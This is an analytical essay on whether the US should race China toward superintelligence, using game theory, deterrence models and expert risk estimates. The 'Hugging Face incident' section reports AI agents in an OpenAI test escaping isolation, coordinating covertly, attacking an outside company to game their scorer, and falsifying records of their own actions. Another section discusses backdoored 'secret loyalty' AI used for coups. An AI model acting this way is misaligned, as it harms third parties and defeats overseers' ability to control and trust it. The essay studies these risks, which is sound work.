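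In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues warn that a race might lead to war, that the United States might lose the race it started, and that the winner might lose control of the AI. They criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then pressure China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet. If it is not, the United States could start the race it fears by acting as though it had already begun. They advise working on AI safety both alone and with China, because shared research would help whichever country reached superintelligence first.

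### Using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race

Some strategists hope that the threat of attack could keep both sides from trying to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) summarise the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage.

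The analogy with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, when it judges that a rival's AI project is about to become too powerful. Mueller expects that outsiders will struggle to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. They may act too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait until the project has already succeeded. Rendall and colleagues add that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a project at all, and the alternative is to bomb a nuclear power's territory.

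The threat might also fail to deter because sabotage costs little. Mueller points out that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will probably fail. Covert attacks are also hard to trace, so the victim may not know whom to punish. The two sides could end up constantly sabotaging each other's data centres without either giving up the race.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whatever happens in the race. They propose making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled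 forces. A country that could survive temporarily falling behind would have less reason to attack the leader.

Threats might work better for enforcing an agreement. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, distinguishes a strike made out of fear from a threat against a country that has broken a clearly defined safety standard. With a standard in place, each government knows in advance what would provoke an attack and can avoid doing it. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so no country would have a large lead to protect.

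## Who would hold the power: a state, a company or the AI itself?

Premise 4 of the arms-race argument is that the leader holds the power its AI creates. People who make the argument usually have a country in mind, as if the United States could command AI the way it commands an army. But the AI might not do what its developers intend, and I. J. Good's claim already depended on the machine being docile enough to control. Or the AI might obey a handful of people who use it against the rest of their society.

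### Why speed cuts into safety work

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the danger of racing. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most capable AI it has built or deployed. Its *safety range* extends to the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. Ordinary AI research raises the frontier, and safety research widens the range. The developer needs *risk evaluation* to know roughly where the frontier and the limit of the range are. It must also have *capability restraint*, the ability to stop or slow down whenever the frontier is about to pass that limit.

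Racing directly weakens restraint, because a company that won't stop for fear of falling behind gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, so that research also loses much of its value.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. The table uses invented numbers, and the safety range starts out 6 points above the frontier.

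| Case | Frontier rises each month by | Safety range rises each month by | Frontier leaves the range after | Capability gained safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 2 points | 1 point | 6 months | 12 points |
| Racing, with safety research no faster | 4 points | 1 point | 2 months | 8 points |
| Racing, with safety research twice as fast | 4 points | 2 points | 3 months | 12 points |

In the middle row, AI 10 points above today's is unsafe when it arrives, although the same developer could have built it safely at normal speed. In the bottom row, racing only makes the developer reach the limit sooner, at the same level of capability.

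People who favour racing have two reasons to expect something like the bottom row. Safety methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, so researchers need the newest models to study. Capable AI can also do safety research itself, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both made part of their plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models while it is at the frontier. That is true of human researchers, but AI researchers that work twice as fast could make up the difference. It is harder to answer their point that a company in a close race has reason to put most of its people and AI agents to work on making models more capable, in which case safety research won't speed up as much.

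AI also can't do much to speed up legislation, treaties or public debate. These matter because controlling the AI would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that somebody could still misuse an obedient AI, a rival could start a preventive war, and competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It meant each agent to work on its own task, cut off from the other agents and the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway, and in under a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published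 their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents cooperated on ways to fool the automated scorer, and that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had misunderstood how the scorer worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

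The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI stopped the agents, so this was not a full loss of control, but it was slow to notice them. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know the board existed. In Carlsmith's terms, the frontier had left the safety range and OpenAI's risk evaluation had missed it.

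Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, blames people for the incident. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the isolated computers meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed" (quoted in Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Other researchers think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But even if LeCun is right, the incident is a reason not to race, since a company in a hurry is more likely to build leaky containment.

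OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and tightened its safeguards. So at least one leading company could still restrain itself for a while. About a week after publishing its account of the incident, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described as a major advance in areas including coding and cybersecurity. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

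### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

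Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure on October 3. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, though he said he wasn't claiming precision. The figure reflects basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

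LeCun told Forlini in an interview published on October 1 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is somewhere in between. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published on September 10, Marcus (2026) dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 but wrote that AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real.

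Surveys don't settle the question. In 2023, the median answer from thousands of AI researchers was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. In a forecasting tournament the year before, specialists thought an AI catastrophe several times as likely as superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) did. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that the organisers checked after they had resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

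None of these figures measures how much racing adds to the risk, which is what matters for the arms-race argument. Someone who agrees with LeCun can ignore the objection that the AI might end up in control. But if, as Hubinger thinks, the chance of everyone dying is already above 10 percent, even a modest increase would be a very serious risk to take for a lead.

### Who in the leading country would be in charge?

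When officials say that America leads in AI, they mean that a few American companies do. Whoever could give orders to an AI that always obeyed would have enormous power. That person might be the president, the head of a company or an engineer with the right password.

Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and many officials to keep the country running, so these people can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs. Davidson discussed the main ways this could happen in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*.

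A head of government could use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power. Elected leaders already do this without AI, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups. AI could help such a leader write propaganda, watch opponents and find weaknesses in constitutional law. Later, the leader might replace soldiers and police with machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal force of drones and robots to put down any uprising.

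A company could begin a bid for power with its own most advanced model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers using unrestricted access to their company's next system to gradually gain power for themselves. They could have such a system for months before the public had anything similar, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company with a big enough lead might also build its own AI-controlled weapons, which Davidson calls "self-built hard power", though a government would probably notice the factories.

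The people who build an AI could also give it a secret loyalty. It would work normally until whoever it was loyal to gave it different instructions. If the army depended on that AI, this person or group could take control of the army without persuading any soldiers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls a sudden takeover of this kind a "snap coup" and notes that an outsider could plant the backdoor in a cyberattack. A foreign rival could therefore gain control of the leader's AI without winning the race.

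Progress on keeping AI under control wouldn't prevent any of this and could make it easier, because an AI that reliably does what its developers want is a better tool for a coup than one that might refuse or pursue its own goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that there may therefore be a partial trade-off between preventing AI from seizing power and preventing people from using AI to seize it.

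### What could stop them?

Countries have long guarded against coups by dividing their armed forces, so that no single commander controls all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that a similar division would work for AI only if no one group could disable every means of recovery. Suppose the army, the police and the courts can each shut down a rogue system. A plotter then has to neutralise all three, but if they all rely on the same company's model, one engineer with a backdoor may be able to do so.

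Competition between American AI companies provides some protection against one of them seizing power, because that company would face others with comparable AI. A single national project, like the proposed Manhattan Project for AI, would remove that protection, but it might also end the race between the companies, which would help with safety.

A government can require companies to allow inspections, but in the autumn of 2026 much still depended on what the companies chose to do. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that neither OpenAI nor other companies had a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Ball wanted such a policy, but Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several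 states.

Racing weakens these checks by giving companies a reason to be secretive. A company that wants to keep its ideas from China has to tell fewer people what it is doing, and some of the people left out might have objected. A larger lead would also leave fewer people outside the company with AI capable of resisting it, so a lead big enough to dominate China would be big enough to dominate the rest of America too.

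### Is a careful leader safer than a careless one?

People who favour racing can accept these dangers and reply that somebody will build the AI anyway. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said the ban would let China take the lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks", TheWrap reported. On this view, if the AI is dangerous whoever builds it, the most careful developer should build it first. A developer that is ahead also has time to slow down near the end of the race, which is how Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead.

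How much time a lead buys is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *p* of its normal speed, a rival that keeps going at that normal speed catches up after

*L*/(1 − *p*) months

A developer with a six-month lead can stop for six months, work at half speed for 12 months or work at three quarters of normal speed for 24 months before its rival catches up. In the top row of the earlier table, the safety range rises half as fast as the frontier, so a developer that reaches the limit of the range has to drop to half speed to stay safe. It could do that for a year with a six-month lead, but for only two months with a one-month lead.

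There is a real case for racing early and slowing down late, because safety researchers can probably learn more from a month with a very capable model than from a month with a weak one. But the leader has to recognise when to slow down, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that it might not. It also has to slow down when its AI is most valuable and its competitors are most worrying, and years of racing would leave it poorly prepared to do that.

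Using the American lead to make AI safer also requires the American companies to slow down together. The United States may be six months ahead of China, but Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other in November. If one of them stopped for six months, the other would pass it long before China did.

Theft could cancel the benefit. If a careful developer builds a dangerous model and a careless rival steals it, the careful developer has made the danger arrive sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects a model against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three.

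The leader also has to be more careful than its rival, and people tend to assume their own side is. Democracy is some reason to expect more care, because journalists, courts and voters can punish a reckless company or government. But it doesn't make a company's containment more secure, and the worst publicly known incident of AI agents escaping their developer's control happened in America.

A leader that spends its lead on safety should behave differently from one that is merely ahead:

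- It would say in advance which test results would make it stop, and then stop when a model produced them, even if a competitor was close.
- It would use the months between finishing a model and releasing it mainly to test the model, instead of using it to build the next one faster. A delayed release can look the same from outside in both cases.
- It would log incidents and let independent investigators examine the worst ones, as METR proposes in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
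- It would publish how much of its computing power goes to safety research, and let somebody check the figure.

OpenAI's delayed training runs and its cooperation with the investigators count in its favour by these standards. Its record on computing power is worse. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise.

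## When is racing the best reply to a rival who races?

Even if premise 5 of the arms-race argument is true and China will race whatever the United States does, racing may not be the United States' best reply. In game theory, a player's *best reply* is the choice with the best expected outcome given what the other player does. If two hurried projects are more likely to end in disaster than one, a country might do better to let its rival go ahead alone.

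### A game with two players

Two sides each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster such as loss of control is worth 0 to both sides. A rival's safe win is worth *v*, normally between 0 and 1. If only one side races, it wins, and the probability of disaster is *d*₁. If both race, each wins half the time, and the probability of disaster is *d*₂.

The value of *v* describes which gambles a government would accept. If *v* is 0.8, the government is indifferent between a certain, safe win for its rival and a gamble in which the government has an 80 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster.

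Against a rival who races, holding back is worth (1 − *d*₁)*v*. Racing is worth (1 − *d*₂)(1 + *v*)/2, because if there is no disaster, the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or *v*. So racing is the best reply when

(1 − *d*₂)(1 + *v*)/2 > (1 − *d*₁)*v*

Suppose the probability of disaster is 10 percent if one side races and 30 percent if both do.

| Value of a rival's safe win (*v*) | Holding back is worth | Racing is worth | Best reply to a racing rival |
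|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | Race |
| About 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.63 | Hold back |

The threshold of 0.64 depends on how much danger the second racer adds. The general formula is (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − 2*d*₁ + *d*₂). If *d*₁ stays at 10 percent and *d*₂ rises to 50 percent, the threshold falls to 0.38. If *d*₂ is also 10 percent, the threshold is 1, and racing is the best reply for anyone who would rather win than lose. Setting *d*₂ equal to *d*₁ assumes that one side's restraint adds no safety. But two independent projects that each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster have a 19 percent chance between them, even if competition leads neither to cut corners.

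Holding back could also make a disaster more likely, if the more careful side holds back and this lets a reckless rival win. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify restraint in AI, finds this in one of its calibrated examples, where measures that made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe raised the worldwide risk of one because the follower kept racing. In that case racing is the best reply at any *v* up to 1.

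The game also assumes that a side that holds back always loses, which is too pessimistic if it holds back only partly. If that side still won one time in three, holding back would be as good as racing even at *v* = 0.2.

### What the last-invention claim does to *v*

In this game, the last-invention claim implies that *v* is near zero. If the winner's AI makes every later discovery and the winner keeps the results, the loser has no way to defend itself and nothing to bargain with. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warnings about a Chinese victory also imply that *v* is about zero.

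When *v* is zero, holding back against a racing rival is worth nothing, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. Any lesser danger makes no difference to the choice, which is why people who accept the last-invention claim can be so unmoved by warnings about safety. At *v* = 0.05, racing is still the best reply even when it raises the probability of disaster from 10 percent to 91 percent.

A government with *v* at 0.05 would rather take a 90 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent chance of victory than let its rival win safely. If the disaster is everyone's death, most of its citizens would surely disagree if they thought about it. People in a country that lost the race might be poorer and have less say in world affairs, but they could still live long lives, perhaps longer than now if the winner sold them its medicines.

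The last-invention claim is about who does the inventing, not how the winner treats the loser. *v* is near zero only if the winner can dominate the loser and uses that power terribly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would allow complete domination.

*v* measures which risks people would take, so it can be large even when the prize for winning is enormous. Hardly anyone would accept a 90 percent chance of death for a 10 percent chance of becoming a thousand times richer. This counts against a reply that a supporter of racing could make, that *v* is small because life under a foreign superpower might look almost worthless compared with winning if winning would make a country a thousand times richer.

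### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Whether the two sides could agree to hold back together depends instead on how joint restraint compares with racing alone. Let *J* be what joint restraint is worth to each side. The table shows one side's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | *J* | (1 − *d*₁)*v* |
| Race | 1 − *d*₁ | (1 − *d*₂)(1 + *v*)/2 |

If *v* is 0.2 and the probabilities of disaster are unchanged, racing alone is worth 0.9, a two-sided race 0.42, and holding back alone 0.18.

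*J* is 0.6 under an agreement where AI arrives later and safely, but one side still gets it first and leaves the other with 0.2. The game is then a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint (0.6) to a two-sided race (0.42). If the agreement has both sides share most of the benefits, *J* is 0.95 and the game is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise.

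In both games, the best reply to a rival who races is to race. Showing that AI development is an assurance game therefore rebuts the claim that an agreement is hopeless, but not the claim that a country shouldn't slow down alone. It supports slowing down on the condition that the rival does too. Slowing down against a rival who is determined to race makes sense only if *v* is above the threshold.

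If *v* is above the threshold but racing alone still beats joint restraint, the game is chicken. With *v* at 0.7 and *J* at 0.85, for example, each side wants to race if the other will slow down, and to slow down if the other will race. Each side then has a reason to announce that it will never slow down, even if it would.

Katzke and Futerman chose payoffs that make the race to superintelligence an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how much danger this takes. It gives today's world a value of 0, winning a value of *W* and disaster a value of −*D*. If *q* is the probability that a newly built superintelligence causes a disaster, racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. That is worse than a joint pause when

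*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is an assurance game once *q* passes 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The value of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that races alone cannot lose to its rival. The post uses these low thresholds to rebut a commentator who had argued that an agreement can't work unless the probability of disaster is well above 50 percent.

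But the fear of losing affects how much trust an agreement needs. In the example with *J* at 0.95, a side should hold back only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will too. If *v* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, 60 percent is enough. People who describe a Chinese victory as the end of everything therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if the game is an assurance game.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, get a different formula. The first country to build AGI receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either of them has accelerated. A country that doesn't accelerate has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

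(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game when *c* is larger. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the changeover comes at a cost of 2. Here the gap between winning and losing does matter, because joint restraint means something else. In the forum post, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND report, both countries build AGI at a normal pace, and one of them still gets it first. Pacing is closer to the RAND version, so an agreement to pace would be more stable if it also said how the countries would share the benefits.

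In both models, a single racer creates the full risk of catastrophe, so racing is always the best reply to a rival who races. Abraham and colleagues say the strategies might change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely.

Other researchers also find that greater danger can make cooperation possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race between the United States and China could have this effect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a race over time. When the risk is low, firms keep going whatever their rivals do, but when it is high, they prefer to stop if their rivals stop.

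Dasdan (2026) is more pessimistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that AI development is like a prisoner's dilemma if certain conditions on the payoffs hold, and ranks it as a harder cooperation problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan's computer-checked proofs establish what happens if racing is the best choice whatever others do, but people disagree about whether it is.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

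Real developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and later work on AI races often starts from its model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first AI. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

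A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The earlier game's *v* equals 1 − *e*, so the last-invention claim implies that *e* is close to 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ.

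- Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*.
- Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ, because that is the probability that the follower's own AI is safe.

The follower stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

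leader's safety = min(1, Δ/*e*)

For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a follower with enmity of 0.6 can choose safety of up to 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower would overtake, because overtaking would be worth about 0.5 to it and staying behind only 0.32. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.2 to the follower. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for other values.

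| Leader ahead by | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows how belief in the last-invention claim could create danger. If both teams come to believe it, enmity rises, and a leader who was 0.3 ahead and perfectly safe now takes a 70 percent risk of disaster, even though the technology has not changed.

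In the bottom row, even mildly hostile teams end up taking no precautions. This seems absurd, and it comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins. Either of two equal teams can win by being very slightly less careful than the other, so they keep undercutting each other until no safety is left. If luck also helped decide the winner, a tiny cut in safety would only slightly improve a team's chances and would often not be worth the risk.

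The leader in the model uses as much of its lead as it can for safety because it gains nothing from finishing earlier. Real companies have other uses for a lead, such as selling the product sooner or getting even further ahead. Someone who wants to restrict chip exports to China could use the formula to argue that a bigger American lead would be safer, but that argument depends on American companies using the lead for safety.

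### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when nobody can choose the teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1 and each team's capability equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
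| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a close race more likely. The average gap between the best team and the next best is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

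Information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety it must cut to win, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would be enough. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A *decisiveness* parameter sets how reliably the better-performing state wins. As it grows without limit, the leader's safety again becomes min(1, Δ/*e*). Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, and openness about capabilities is then riskier than secrecy. When luck plays a bigger part, openness is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. In one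 of the paper's examples, openness becomes riskier than secrecy once decisiveness passes 6, the level at which a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets less protection from its own care. This version seems closer to AI, since a company in second place can also lose control of its agents.

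*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This makes it hard to infer from AI companies' behaviour that racing is good for anyone, including the companies.

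### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a purely selfish country would support a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two countries either races, with a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. A country that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to. The model has four other parameters:

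- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leading country is.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), sets how much luck matters.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is *C*, so a disaster is worth −*C* to both countries.

When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

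1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing while the other country pauses has the same effect on a country's chance of winning as an extra 0.15 of capability.

Suppose the countries are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), luck matters fairly little (σ = 0.1) and *C* is 2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
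| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A country that races alone increases its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but the added danger leaves it slightly worse off than if both paused. So this is an assurance game. If *C* were below about 1.6, each country would race whatever the other did. If it were above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

Because *C* is measured against the gap between winning and losing, these thresholds can be converted into values of *v*. With *W* at 1, *v* is *C*/(1 + *C*). Joint restraint becomes stable when *v* reaches about 0.61, but pausing is the best reply to a racing rival only when *v* reaches about 0.90. The second threshold is much higher than the 0.64 in the simple game because pausing alone only lowers the chance of disaster here from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

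Both thresholds fall if luck matters more, because cutting safety is then a less reliable way to win. Doubling σ lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A pause that would be stable between equal rivals can also fail when one of them is ahead. With *C* still at 2, a follower that is 0.1 behind races whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is to race as well. If the gap is 0.2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the follower still races. Roussel and colleagues call that outcome "Subversion".

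They argue that governments are starting to see *C* as higher, citing experts' open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This is some evidence of concern, but the people who decide may not share it. The model's 15 percent risk comes from surveys of experts. Anyone who dismisses the danger as a hoax, as President Trump has, would put the risk at zero and race however large *C* was.

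### Grace's objection

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, objects to calling AI an arms race. In a classic arms race, one side can at least in theory get ahead and win. Grace's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023) argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying could be a mistake.

Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and that they should sprint first because they can do it more carefully. Whether this makes sense depends on how much more likely the ice is to break with a second sprinter (*d*₂ − *d*₁ in the simple game) and how bad it would be to arrive after Bob (*v*). Grace lists both as things that matter, along with how other people respond. Someone who calls AI an arms race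 has made assumptions about all three without estimating any of them.

Grace also points out that the people deciding whether to race have different payoffs from everyone else. Most of the public has little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. In the game, *v* may be near 1 for the public and near 0 for a founder whose company would go bankrupt. Racing could be the founder's best reply even when it is terrible for the country. Governments have the same problem, since a president facing an election may care more about visibly losing a lead than about a risk years away.

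Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, rejects the common argument that AI must be a race because everyone is obviously racing. People are behaving as if it were a race, but they could be making a mistake. Grace imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city in that position doesn't have a good reason to join in just because the others are doing it.

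This is right, but a country still has to respond to a rival that is making a mistake. If the soldiers in a neighbour's horse will attack every city in the region, a city that leaves its own horse outside is only partly protected. Grace's distinction matters more for premise 5. Nobody can talk China's government out of racing if racing really is in China's interest, but better evidence might change the government's mind if it is racing because it has misjudged the danger.

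### Does a close race make a truce more attractive?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away might reasonably run. If both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

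The simple game gives the same result. With *v* at 0.2 and a 30 percent chance of disaster, a two-sided race is worth 0.42 to a country with an even chance of winning and 0.67 to one with a 95 percent chance. If joint restraint is worth 0.6, two evenly matched countries would both prefer it, and a country would refuse only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 82 percent. Negotiations might therefore fail if both governments are overconfident, because each may think its chance is that high.

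Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that a longer lead may bring ever larger rewards. They answer that these rewards are smallest when the countries are nearly level, and that a rival can cancel out an early investment by matching it. This answer is less convincing, because if each step ahead makes the next one more valuable, even a small early lead is worth having for the later gains it leads to.

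The footrace also leaves out cheating, because both runners can see whether the other has stopped. In the simple game, when joint restraint is worth 0.6, racing alone is worth 0.9, so equally matched rivals would both want an agreement and both be tempted to break it. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would stay at the frontier and give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. This would raise the value of cooperation and make it harder for a secret project to get ahead.

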